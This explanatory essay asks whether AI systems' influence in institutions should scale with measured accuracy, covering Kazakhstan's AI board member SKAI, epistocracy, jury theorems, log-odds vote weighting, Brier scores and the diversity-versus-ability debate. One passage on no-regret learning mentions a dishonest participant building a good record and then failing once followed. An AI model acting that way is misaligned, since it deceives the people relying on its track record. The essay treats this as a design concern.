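# Should the influence of AI systems in institutions scale with measured accuracy?

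## What does it mean to tie an AI system's influence to its accuracy?

Some people argue that an institution should give an AI system more influence over its decisions as the system proves more accurate. The institution might be a court, a ministry, a hospital or a company board, and the system's influence might range from writing memos that officials read to having the power to act alone. Political philosophers since Plato have asked a similar question about whether people who know more should hold more power. Applying the idea to AI systems also requires a way to score judgments and a rule for turning scores into influence, both of which the older debate could leave vague.

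### A board member called SKAI

An AI system already has a formal vote on the board of Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, which controls many of the country's biggest oil, uranium, rail and power businesses. The government, the fund's sole shareholder, elected SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to the board in September 2025, and the fund announced the appointment on October 2. SKAI can vote on strategic, financial and governance decisions, according to Marabai's *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (2025).

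According to *First in the Region* (2025), by the fund Samruk-Kazyna, SKAI builds on Alem LLM, a Kazakh-language model, and runs in a closed circuit on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies. It analyses internal and external regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. The fund promised better-informed decisions, but gave no accuracy figure and mentioned no test. The government came closer to a claim about accuracy in the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), an account of SKAI's first meeting. It credited the "accuracy and independence" of SKAI's analytics with reducing the influence of human factors, but also gave no figure.

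At that meeting SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had grown by 75% in a year, to 721 billion tenge. Both figures can be calculated from the fund's own accounts. SKAI also predicted that purchases would significantly exceed the year's plan, but nobody can score that prediction because it came without a probability or a definition of "significantly".

By the end of 2025 SKAI had taken part in six of the seven board meetings since its election, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. The board assessed its own work that year by surveying its members, its committees and the corporate secretary's staff. The criteria for choosing directors in Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* include experience, education and business reputation, but not a scored record of past judgments, so the other directors did not have to pass an accuracy test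 either. The fund's plan to expand the use of AI in its companies is more telling, because Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* sets a target of up to 70% of decisions "taken with AI support within two years" without any condition on accuracy.

The vote may also be unlawful. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, pointed out that Kazakhstan's company law allows only a natural person to be a director. Ospanov also asked who would sign SKAI's ballot when the board votes by correspondence, as it did at 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025. According to Birchall (2026), in *Bots in the boardroom*, the country's financial regulator holds that the appointment breaches national law. SKAI still had its seat in November 2026, as a pilot, but its future is now less certain. Investigators detained Nurlan Zhakupov, the chief executive who introduced it, that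 month on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. A successor took over on December 1, and the government has a month to draft reforms of the fund, according to Smolina (2026), in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*.

SKAI has influence but no published record. People who want influence to follow accuracy would give an AI system a vote only after it had such a record.

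### Epistocracy and epistemic democracy

Epistocracy is rule in which political power depends on knowledge or competence. John Stuart Mill proposed a mild form, plural voting. In *Thoughts on Parliamentary Reform* (1859), he suggested that if an unskilled labourer had one vote, a skilled one should have two and a member of a learned profession five or six. He defended the scheme again in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). Mill used occupation as a stand-in for intelligence because he had no better measure, and he wanted examinations so that a poor person could earn the extra votes too. He also held that the educated must never have enough votes to outvote everyone else combined.

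The philosopher Jason Brennan would exclude incompetent voters rather than give wiser ones extra votes, as Mill would. *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (Brennan, 2011) argues that nobody should have to submit to incompetent voters, just as nobody should have to submit to an incompetent surgeon. His competence principle covers decisions that deprive people of life, liberty or property by force, or significantly alter their prospects. It holds that such a decision is unjust if the body making it is incompetent or morally unreasonable, or makes it in an incompetent and morally unreasonable way. Brennan starts with criminal juries, arguing that a jury has no authority over a defendant if it ignores the evidence or convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. He extends the argument to officials and then to electorates. He thinks excluding incompetent voters would be less unjust than universal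 suffrage, though not perfectly just.

Brennan's competence principle has little to do with average accuracy, although some people cite him in support of accurate machines. The principle concerns how a body reaches its decisions, so a jury that guesses the correct verdict still violates it. It also applies to each case separately. If a jury convicts one person irrationally, Brennan thinks that person has a decisive objection, even if the jury judged every other case well. Anyone whose case an AI system handled badly would have the same objection, even if the system's average accuracy was excellent.

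Epistemic democracy is the view that democracy is justified at least partly because it tends to reach correct decisions. The philosopher Joshua Cohen wrote in 1986 that this view assumes that there is a standard of correctness independent of how anyone votes, that votes express beliefs about what meets that standard and not just what the voter wants, and that voters are willing to revise those beliefs when they learn what others think. Epistemic democrats therefore agree with epistocrats that some political decisions are better than others, but disagree with them about who finds the better ones. An epistemic democrat can welcome an accurate AI system as a source of evidence for voters and legislators without wanting it to have a vote.

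### From competent people to accurate systems

The case for giving more competent people more influence seems to extend easily to machines. Power over others needs a justification, and competence supplies part of one. A track record, meaning a participant's past judgments scored against outcomes that are now known, is better evidence of competence than the job titles Mill had to rely on. Anyone can score a machine's record the same way as a person's. If the machine's record is better, the argument goes, the machine should have more influence.

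A track record covers only what someone can score. For Brennan, a competent juror must be both well informed and morally reasonable, and a long run of good forecasts about bond yields is no evidence of moral reasonableness.

AI systems also differ from voters in ways unrelated to skill. Voters have to live under the result, while SKAI pays no taxes and will never lose a job at the railway. Having no stake removes one motive for voting badly, but it also removes one reason to be given a vote. Many philosophers hold that anyone subject to political power should have some say in it. Brennan rejects this view, but if it is right, ill-informed citizens keep a claim to a vote however poorly they score. Accuracy is the only justification for giving influence to a system with no interests of its own, so that justification disappears if the system stops being accurate.

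A second difference is that AI systems can be copied. A thousand copies of one model given the same prompt amount to little more than one opinion, because they tend to make mistakes on the same cases, whereas citizens who agree may have reached their view in different ways. If every accurate participant got a vote, whoever runs the model could gain votes by making more copies.

Giving weight to an AI system also gives some weight to the people who own or configure it, and they may have no track record at all. SKAI joined the board as an independent director, but it runs on the hardware of a company that the fund controls. Ospanov notes that human operators have to upload its materials and set up its participation. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News that people write SKAI's prompts and that outsiders will never learn how they framed them.

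### How much say, and by what rule

"Influence" covers several different arrangements. What separates them is what happens when the humans disagree with the system, or do nothing.

| Form of influence | What the system's output does | What it takes to go the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Informs the people who decide | Nothing |
| Presumption | Stands unless an official rebuts it | Reasons that meet a set standard |
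| Weighted vote | Adds a fixed amount to one side | Enough votes on the other side |
| Trigger | Starts a set step, such as a review, on reaching a set value | A power to halt the step |
| Authority to act alone | Settles the matter | An appeal, or a change to the system |

Most AI in boardrooms is still at the top of this table. Birchall describes an AI agent that directors at Lloyds Banking Group reportedly use for agenda planning and analysis. International Holding Company, in Abu Dhabi, has a non-voting AI observer on its board. The trigger is a less familiar form. A law could, for instance, start a regulatory process when a forecast exceeds some probability.

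An AI system's formal label is a poor guide to its decision weight, which is how far one participant's judgment can change the outcome. SKAI was one of seven board members when it joined, according to Fergana News, and the board decides by simple majority. If everyone votes, SKAI's vote changes the result only when the other six split three to three. A fund-services executive told Birchall that some boards with no AI member have used AI to break a stalemate, so in those cases an AI that was only an adviser settled the question. A presumption can carry even more weight if officials are too busy to write rebuttals.

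Tying influence to accuracy also requires a rule for how influence responds to a score. Under a proportional rule, weight rises continuously with measured accuracy. The best-known version weights a judge who is right with probability *p* by the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)). A threshold rule gives no influence below a pass mark and a fixed amount above it. Brennan's restricted suffrage works this way. A capped rule lets weight grow with the score up to a fixed maximum, and Mill's plural voting had such a maximum.

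Suppose the pass mark is 80%, and two systems have true accuracies of 79% and 81%. A threshold rule passes one and fails the other, though a modest test could easily rank them in the wrong order. A proportional rule treats them almost alike, but somebody has to choose its scale, and that choice affects how much influence a system gains as it improves. Going from 90% to 95% accuracy adds only five points, yet it halves the errors. A cap on influence protects against a system whose score overstates its accuracy, but it sacrifices some accuracy whenever the score is correct.

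### Scoring a forecaster

All these rules need a numerical measure of accuracy. For forecasts, the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is a stated probability and *o* is the outcome. A lower score is better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Suppose three forecasters predict the same ten events, seven of which happen.

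| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% for every event | 0.21 |
| B | 100% for every event | 0.30 |
| C | 90% for the seven that happen, 30% for the three that do not | 0.034 |

A and B each favor the correct answer seven times out of ten, so counting correct answers ranks them equally. The Brier score also penalizes B for overconfidence. B would have scored better, at 0.25, by answering 50% every time.

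Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone can be of little use. A's is perfect here, but its forecasts don't distinguish one event from another. Anyone with a decision to make would find C's forecasts more useful, even though C is imperfectly calibrated, since the events it put at 90% all happened and those it put at 30% never did.

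The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe, which matters if power depends on the score. A forecaster who believes an event has probability *p* but states *q* expects a score of *p*(1−*q*)² + (1−*p*)*q*². This is lowest, and therefore best, when *q* equals *p*, so overstating or understating confidence makes the expected score worse.

The score cannot measure the quality of a decision that has no yes-or-no outcome. Samruk-Kazyna's board considered 79 issues in 2025, including bond terms, budgets and the purchase of stakes in other companies. One could score a forecast that a project will finish on time, but not the judgment that the fund should build it.

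### Would governments have to listen?

In 2019 the technology ethicist Fiona McEvoy made a direct case for giving AI a place in government. It runs roughly as follows.

1. People who take political decisions have a duty to take the best ones they can, within their abilities and resources.
2. The duty covers methods as well as effort. Where a provably better way of deciding exists, officials must adopt it unless they have an exceptional or overriding reason not to. McEvoy draws here on a later version of Brennan's competence principle.
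3. Human political judgment is often bad. First impressions and fatigue distort it, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that political experts' confidence rose with their expertise while their accuracy did not.
4. Algorithms tend to do at least as well as people where events are hard to predict. In a review of 136 studies that compared clinical with mechanical judgment, the mechanical method won in about half.
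5. So if engineers build a system that is both demonstrably better and ethically sound, governments will have a moral obligation to refer to it.

The conclusion is conditional, and McEvoy thought no system yet met the condition. The fourth step is weaker than it looks, because those studies compared judgments that people could check, and political decisions are often hard to check. McEvoy acknowledges this difficulty and suggests judging a policy against simulated alternatives. She adds that if nobody can tell whether the system chose the best option, it is also hard to tell that it did damage. But this reply weakens her own argument, because in that case nobody has shown the system to be superior, so the obligation never begins.

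There is also a gap between her premises and her conclusion. She writes that officials should "refer (if not defer)" to a superior system, but concludes only that they should consult it, take its suggestions seriously and use them to review their own opinions. Under the second step of her argument, however, officials should *adopt* the better method. If the system decides better alone than officials do when they consult it, they should defer to it unless there are overriding reasons not to. Every objection about fairness, consent and accountability would then have to qualify as an overriding reason.

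To justify consultation, however, McEvoy does not need to show that the system is better than the officials, because a somewhat worse system can still be worth consulting if it errs on different cases. Officials who accept a duty to consult must also decide how much to change their own judgment when the system disagrees, and McEvoy offers no measure for that.

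## How much weight would a given accuracy justify?

For simple yes-or-no questions, probability theory provides the measure that McEvoy leaves out. If we know how often each participant is right, we can calculate which voting rule makes the group right most often. These results come from research on juries and committees that is much older than AI, and they rest on assumptions that real institutions seldom meet.

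### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the first of these results in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses between two options, one of which is correct, by majority vote. Condorcet assumed that every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, that *p* is above one half, and that voters err independently. Independence means that learning one voter is wrong doesn't change the probability that the others are wrong.

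Under those assumptions, a larger group is more likely to be right (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. If each voter is right less than half the time, a larger group is more likely to be wrong. *A (mainly epistemic) case for multiple-vote majority rule* (Bradley and Thompson, 2011) calculates that 10,005 voters reach the correct answer 98% of the time if each is right 51% of the time, but only 2% of the time if each is right 49% of the time.

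Independence is hard to satisfy. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but voters who have all heard the same lying witness will still tend to err together. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann explain why it doesn't help to hold the shared evidence fixed and require only that the voters' remaining errors be independent. The voters must then be right more often than wrong given that evidence, and they probably won't be when it is misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the promise of infallible crowds is untenable, though they still defend the weaker claim that larger groups tend to do better.

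An accurate AI system would violate a different assumption, that all participants are equally likely to be right. If one participant is right far more often than the rest, counting all votes equally wastes information.

### One system and five people

Suppose a panel has one AI system that is right 90% of the time and five people who are each right 60% of the time. They must answer a yes-or-no question. Both answers are equally likely beforehand, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The members' errors are independent, and each member is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no.

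Under these conditions, the best rule gives each participant the log-odds weight, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), and chooses the side with more total weight. Nitzan and Paroush (1982) proved this in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984) proved it independently in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*.

The rule follows from Bayes' rule, which turns prior odds into new odds by multiplying them by the strength of the evidence. Before anyone votes, the odds of yes against no are 1 to 1. A participant with accuracy *p* votes yes with probability *p* if yes is correct, and with probability 1−*p* if it is not. A yes vote therefore multiplies the odds by *p*/(1−*p*), and a no vote divides them by the same amount. Because the errors are independent, one can simply multiply all these factors together:

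$$\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{votes})}{P(\text{no}\mid\text{votes})}=\prod_{i\text{ votes yes}}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\;\times\prod_{i\text{ votes no}}\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each yes vote adds ln(*p*/(1−*p*)) and each no vote subtracts it. Yes is the more probable answer exactly when the sum is positive, and always choosing the more probable answer makes the panel right as often as possible.

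On this panel the system's weight is ln 9, or 2.20, and each person's is ln 1.5, or 0.41. All five people together have a weight of only 2.03, so under the rule that maximizes accuracy, the system decides every vote. If it votes yes and all five people vote no, the odds are still 9 × (2/3)⁵, or about 1.19 to 1, in favor of yes.

| Rule | What it takes to overrule the system | How often the panel is right |
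|---|---|---|
| Majority of the five people, system excluded | Not applicable | 68.3% |
| One vote each, coin toss on ties | Four people, or three and a lucky toss | 76.9% |
| Votes proportional to accuracy | Four people | 85.5% |
| System decides unless all five people disagree with it | Five people | 89.9% |
| Log-odds weights | Nothing can | 90.0% |

Making votes proportional to accuracy lowers the panel's accuracy by more than four percentage points. The system gets 0.9 votes to each person's 0.6, which on this panel only lets it break ties. This weighting measures accuracy from zero, but on a question with two equally likely answers, someone who is right half the time contributes nothing, and someone who is right 60% of the time is only slightly better than chance.

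The last two rows of the table matter more for institutions. Letting five unanimous people overrule the system lowers the panel's accuracy by about a seventh of a percentage point. Dictatorship is optimal here only by that margin, so an institution with any other reason to keep people involved could give them this power and lose almost no accuracy.

### Weight is not the same as power

A participant's log-odds weight depends only on that participant's accuracy, but Shapley and Grofman point out that the power it brings also depends on who else is voting. With a sixth person on the panel, the people together outweigh the system, 2.43 to 2.20, so the best rule lets them overrule it when they are unanimous. This raises accuracy only to 90.1%, because six people rarely all disagree with the system, and when they do, they are right only slightly more often than not.

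It takes 41 people who are each right 60% of the time to form a majority that is right as often as the system alone. If the system joins them, its weight is still worth only about 5.4 of their votes, so it decides the close cases and is outvoted in the rest. Together they are right about 95% of the time, more often than either the system or the group alone.

A small change in one member's accuracy can also mean that another member should no longer decide alone. In one of Shapley and Grofman's examples, three people are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, and the best rule is to follow the third. If the first improves to 65%, the best rule becomes a simple majority. In another example, two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. Log-odds weights let the two experts decide when they agree and leave the choice to the majority of the other three when the experts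 disagree. With these weights, the group is right 92.7% of the time, compared with 90% for either expert alone and 87.7% for a simple majority. A second AI system could similarly restore some influence to people, provided that the two systems did not tend to make the same mistakes.

*Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) found that, under some assumptions about how expertise varies, letting a panel's best member decide alone is far more likely to be the optimal rule than simple majority is, especially on large panels. But Shapley and Grofman thought that simple majority might be nearly optimal in large groups. Both claims can be true, because a rule that is almost never optimal can still perform nearly as well as the optimal one.

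Log-odds weighting gives a negative weight to anyone who is right less than half the time, so their vote counts for the opposite side. This is sensible for a faulty sensor, but few electorates would accept it. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, avoids negative weights by giving every voter at least one vote and capping the weight of the most accurate voters.

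### How sure is the 90%?

So far we have assumed that the panel knows everyone's accuracy exactly. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025) call this assumption "highly unrealistic" in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*. An institution has only a track record to go on. Suppose the system was right in 45 of 50 test cases. The 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 79% to 96%. The corresponding weights run from 1.30 to 3.09, so the system could deserve the weight of anywhere from about three people to nearly eight.

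On the five-person panel, the system should be a dictator only if its true accuracy is above 88.4%, and the test is too small to show whether it is. If the test had one more case and the system got it wrong, its score would fall to 45 out of 51, or 88.2%, and the people would regain the power to overrule it. Even a score of 450 out of 500 would not be enough, because it is consistent with any true accuracy from about 87% to 92%.

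However, the mistake may reduce accuracy only slightly. If the system's true accuracy is 79% and the panel always follows it anyway, the panel is right 79% of the time, compared with 79.8% under the best rule. Abramowitz and colleagues found something similar for a panel of five experts, four of whom were right 60% to 70% of the time and one 90%. A rater who put the best expert's accuracy at only 58%, but still ranked everyone correctly, chose weights that made the panel right 89.8% of the time, compared with 90% under perfect weights and 82% under a simple majority. Uncertainty about the weights can therefore affect who holds power much more than how often the group is right.

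Small samples cause a worse problem when the record is perfect. A system that gets ten out of ten has an estimated accuracy of 100%, and the formula gives it infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, showed that when accuracies have to be estimated, no single rule is best for every set of true accuracies. For short records, they study a more cautious rule that weights each participant by estimated accuracy minus one half. On the panel, this gives the system the weight of four people, so the five people can overrule it if they all agree.

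They also consider a Bayesian approach, which starts from a prior belief about how accurate participants tend to be. If every accuracy is equally likely at first, *k* right answers out of *m* lead to an estimate of (*k*+1)/(*m*+2). Ten out of ten then becomes 92%, which gives the system the weight of about six people. The 45 out of 50 becomes 88.5%, which is barely enough for the system to remain a dictator. The answer now depends on the prior, which someone has to choose. A skeptical institution could reasonably start with a lower expectation for a new system.

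### When one mistake is worse than the other

Suppose the panel is deciding whether to license a drug, and wrongly licensing it would be ten times as bad as wrongly refusing. The panel should then license the drug only if the odds in favor are better than 10 to 1. The participants' weights stay the same, but the yes side's total weight must exceed the no side's by more than ln 10, or about 2.30.

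The system's weight is 2.20, so it can no longer license the drug alone. It needs a majority of the people to vote yes too, which adds at least 0.41 to the lead. The people also need the system, because their combined weight of 2.03 is too small even if nobody opposes them. The best rule is therefore to license the drug only if both the system and at least three of the five people vote yes. Even if a wrong yes were only 20% worse than a wrong no, the system would no longer be a dictator, because the five people could block it by all voting no.

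The same method covers cases where one answer is likelier from the start. *Are qualified majority rules special?* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) derives the best supermajority from the voters' ability, their number and the initial bias in favor of the status quo. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* (1984) explains that the best rule can be a simple majority, obedience to one expert or something in between, depending on the accuracies and the decision maker's preferences. A track record can help estimate the accuracies, but somebody still has to judge how much worse one mistake is than another.

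Overall accuracy can also mislead if a system does better on one answer than on the other. If nine out of ten applications deserve refusal, a program that refuses every application is right 90% of the time. But its votes carry no information, so its weight should be zero, not 2.20.

### Weights that follow the record

Another approach starts with equal weights and adjusts them as the outcome of each decision becomes known, without estimating anyone's true accuracy. Computer scientists call one family of these methods weighted majority algorithms. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz developed a related approach, meta-induction, which uses the past success of other predictors to make its own predictions.

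Spelda, Stritecky and Symons (2023), in *No-Regret Learning Supports Voters' Competence*, propose using meta-induction to advise voters. Their preferred version gives each participant the weight e^(η*G), where *G* is the participant's total past success and η is a learning rate that controls how fast weights change. The group's prediction is the weighted average of everyone's predictions. With a learning rate of 0.12, a system that was right in 45 of 50 cases would have about six times the weight of a person who was right in 30. After 100 cases at the same accuracies, it would have about 36 times the person's weight. Log-odds weights would settle at a ratio of 5.4, but these weights keep shifting toward whoever has done best.

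The method comes with a guarantee about regret, which is the gap between the group's total performance and that of the participant who turns out, in hindsight, to have been best. In a standard version, with *N* participants and *T* decisions, where each decision can cost at most one point, total regret is no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{T}{2}\ln N}$$

For the panel of six, the limit is about 30 points over 1,000 decisions, or 0.03 per decision. Over 50 decisions it is 0.13 per decision, which is too loose to be very reassuring. The guarantee does not require independence, and it holds even if some participants try to deceive the group. Spelda and colleagues stress this advantage over always following the current leader, since a dishonest participant could build up a good record and then start failing as soon as others followed.

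But the guarantee is only relative to the best participant. If everyone predicts badly, the group can have almost no regret and still be wrong most of the time. The guarantee also doesn't include the gains from combining judgments. In Shapley and Grofman's group with two experts, it would ensure accuracy close to 90%, while log-odds weights achieve 92.7%. Regret is also totalled over all cases, so a system could do well on a thousand routine cases and fail on the most important one with little effect on its regret, unless the scoring gave that case more weight.

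The method also needs an outcome to score after each round. Spelda and colleagues acknowledge that many policy questions are not prediction games, and suggest that fact-checkers could score some of the claims. The weights would then depend partly on the fact-checkers' judgments. Newcomers are also a problem. Following Schurz, Spelda and colleagues would credit them with the group's record for the rounds they missed, so a new AI system would start with considerable influence that it had not earned.

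Under this proposal every voter would still have one vote. The weights would affect only the advice that voters receive, which they could ignore.

### From weights to unequal votes

In *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century*, the philosopher Thomas Mulligan argues for applying the weights to votes themselves. He contends that epistemic democrats who rely on Condorcet's theorem have undermined their own case for equal votes. The theorem assumes that voters are equally competent. Without that assumption, the same mathematics leads to log-odds weights, which can resemble Mill's plural voting if the least competent voter gets one vote and everyone else gets more. In Mulligan's example, a patient consults four interns, each right 60% of the time, and a specialist who is right 75% of the time. Following the majority gives the patient a 73.4% chance of choosing the right treatment, compared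 with 75% for following the specialist. The best rule is to follow the specialist unless all four interns disagree with the specialist, which gives 76.3%.

Mulligan recognizes that his argument is conditional. He sets aside whether unequal votes would be just, and says he has no idea whether his system would produce better results in reality. But the argument does show that Condorcet's theorem alone cannot justify equal votes. An epistemic democrat could still defend equal votes by arguing that nobody can measure political competence well enough, or safely enough, to weight votes by it.

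Mulligan thinks a procedure called Q can measure voters' competence without anyone knowing which past votes were correct. Q starts with a guess at each voter's competence and uses these guesses to calculate the probability that each past choice was right. It then revises the guesses to fit those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. In effect, voters get high scores by agreeing with others who have high scores.

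Mulligan tested Q on seven simulated voters whose true competences ranged from 25% to 90%. Simple majority voting chose correctly in six of 11 elections, while voting weighted by Q chose correctly in all 11. This is weak evidence, because Q set the weights using those same elections, and the best voter happened to be right in every one. Q estimated that voter's competence at 99%, when it was actually 90%.

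Q relies on the assumption that a unanimous vote is more likely to be right than wrong. Mulligan considers this assumption undemanding, but agreement is good evidence of competence only if voters are not repeating one another's mistakes. Several copies of one AI system would agree constantly, and Q could score them as skilled just because they agree. Officials would also have to record how everyone voted. Mulligan would keep the resulting scores secret to prevent invidious comparisons, but people then couldn't check whether their own weight was fair.

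Bradley and Thompson look for a way to use differences in competence without having anyone impose weights. They worry that a committee that set the weights would be open to abuse and would probably lack legitimacy. Under their multiple-vote majority rule, a group facing ten questions gives each member ten votes to distribute among the questions as they like. Members who want the group to be right will put more votes on the questions they know most about, so votes on any one question are unequal even though everyone has the same total.

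In their simulations, members' accuracy on a question ranged from 14% to 88% and averaged 51%, with different people knowing more about different questions. Fifteen people using simple majority were right 54% of the time on a single question. Multiple-vote majority rule raised this to 90% or 97%, depending on how people distributed their votes, and log-odds weights raised it to 99%. A real group would probably gain less, since the model assumes that errors are independent, that everyone wants the correct answer and that people know where they are most reliable.

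The rule uses what each member is *relatively* good at. A member who is better than everyone else on every question gets no extra influence overall. If, on all ten questions, the AI system is right 90% of the time and each of the five people is right 60% of the time, nobody has a reason to concentrate their votes. So each member puts one vote on each question, and the panel is again right 77% of the time.

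## Can a diverse group beat its most accurate member?

Epistemic democrats can accept that an AI system is more accurate than any person on a panel and still deny that it should decide alone. A group's accuracy depends on how its members' errors are distributed as well as on each member's skill. In the worked panel, the best rule let six people who erred independently overrule a more accurate system when all six agreed. Some epistemic democrats go further and argue that diversity can matter more than ability.

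### When errors cancel out

Suppose a ministry asks three officials to predict how many people will claim a new benefit, and 100,000 do.

| Official | Prediction | Squared error | Squared distance from the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 400 | 625 |
| B | 110 | 100 | 25 |
| C | 125 | 625 | 400 |
| Average | 105 | 375 | 350 |

The average prediction, 105, is closer to the truth than any official's. Its squared error is 25, which is exactly 375 minus 350. The same subtraction works for any predictions *s*₁ to *s*ₙ with average *c*, and any true value θ:

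$$(c-\theta)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\theta)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-c)^2$$

In words, the crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the predictions. This follows from writing each person's error as (*s*ᵢ − *c*) + (*c* − θ), squaring it, and averaging over the group. The cross terms cancel because differences from an average add up to zero. Researchers on collective intelligence call this the diversity prediction theorem. It also applies to Brier scores, which are squared errors.

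The identity guarantees that the crowd does at least as well as its members do on average. The crowd beats its best member only if the spread exceeds the gap between the average error and the best member's error. Here the spread is 350 and the gap is 275, so the crowd does better than its best member. If the officials had predicted 110, 115 and 120, their average of 115 would have been less accurate than the first official's prediction.

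An AI system that predicted 103 would have had a squared error of 9. Averaging all four predictions equally gives 104.5, which is more accurate than the officials' average without the system but less accurate than the system alone.

More diversity also doesn't always make a group more accurate. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, argues that ability and diversity play unequal roles in the identity. If every member's error falls to zero, the crowd must be right. Adding a wild guess increases diversity, but also the average error.

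### Does diversity trump ability?

The best-known argument for diversity concerns groups that also have to search for solutions. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, simulated a search among 2,000 solutions arranged in a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver was a program with three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checked the solutions that many places ahead, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of its three steps led to one. The next program then started from there, and the group stopped when no member could find an improvement.

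In a typical run, the best program working alone averaged 87.3 and the worst 84.3. The ten best programs reached 93.2 as a group, but ten programs chosen at random reached 94.7. The best programs were similar to one another, so they tended to get stuck in the same places. On average, the random groups led by about two points with ten programs per group and by about one point with twenty.

Hong and Page also offered a theorem, with four main conditions:

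1. No problem solver ever makes a solution worse.
2. No problem solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
3. Whenever the group has not reached the best solution, at least one problem solver can improve on the current one.
4. One problem solver has the best average performance.

The theorem also assumes that everyone values solutions the same way, and that the group gets stuck only where every member is stuck. Hong and Page concluded that "diversity trumps ability" under these conditions, meaning that a large enough random group will outperform an equally large group of the best performers from a much larger random draw.

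The political theorist Hélène Landemore built a case for inclusive democracy on this result. In *Majority Rule and the Wisdom of Crowds*, she noted the apparent shortcomings of Condorcet's theorem and found the argument from cognitive diversity particularly compelling. She argues that political problems are varied and hard to predict, so nobody knows in advance whose way of thinking will help with the next one. Deliberation lets a group discard bad suggestions and keep good ones, and the easiest way to bring in many ways of thinking is to include many people. Landemore therefore expects inclusive deliberation to do better than rule by experts on most political problems.

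### The trouble with the theorem

The mathematician Abigail Thompson showed in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that Hong and Page's theorem is false as stated. If two solutions have the same value, problem solvers can keep switching between them and never reach the best one. Assuming that no two solutions are equally good repairs the theorem, but Thompson argued that the repaired version is trivial.

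Thompson's example has six programs, one for each face of a die. A group chosen by rolling the die 50 times almost certainly includes all six programs, so under the theorem's conditions it always finds the best solution. A group made up of the 50 best performers from 10,000 rolls is almost certainly 50 copies of the single best program, and it does no better than one copy. The theorem therefore compares a complete team with one member copied many times. Thompson pointed out that ten people painting a house probably wouldn't all paint the same wall, as ten copies of an algorithm would.

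The theorem's strangest assumption is that a group can contain copies of the same member. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the theorem to hire people, since employers can't clone applicants. But the assumption is realistic for AI, because an institution can easily fill a panel with copies of the best system.

Thompson also denied that diversity explained the results of the simulation, which doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. She reran it with groups chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, and they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. But that measure treats programs with step lengths (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although both can take the same three steps. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied that diversity does explain the results when it is measured by coverage, the number of different steps a group has available.

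In *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, a conference draft, Landemore and Sakai (2024) call the charge of triviality unfair. They argue that every theorem's conclusion is contained in its premises, and that Condorcet's theorem still surprises people. This is a reasonable defense of the mathematics, but the case for democracy also needs the conditions to hold in politics. Romaniega doubts that they do, because citizens disagree about what makes a solution good. The conditions also imply that the random group always reaches the correct answer unanimously, which parliaments rarely do. Romaniega adds that the theorem relies heavily on ability and, properly applied, would support a version of epistocracy.

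Landemore and Sakai searched 2,662 records for later work on the model and found that the result depends on how predictable the problem is. In the original simulation, neighboring solutions have unrelated values, so nothing a program learns in one place helps it elsewhere. Diverse groups did better on problems like this in every simulation they reviewed, except for one variant of the model. On more predictable problems, where good solutions tend to be near each other, experts generally did as well or better.

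Mixed groups often did best. Holman, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity and Democracy*, defined experts as problem solvers whose skill carries over from one problem to another. According to Landemore and Sakai's review, the study's best groups on moderately and highly predictable problems were 80% to 90% experts if members worked one after another. If everyone searched at once and the group kept the best solution from each round, 30% to 50% was enough. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, accept that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but think Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

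Predictability matters for AI because a track record is useful only if skill on past cases carries over to new ones. If it does, groups in the models of groups do better with the AI system included, usually alongside people who think differently. Diverse groups also do better in these models when skill doesn't carry over, but a high score would then be a poor reason to give the system influence.

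### What only the people affected know

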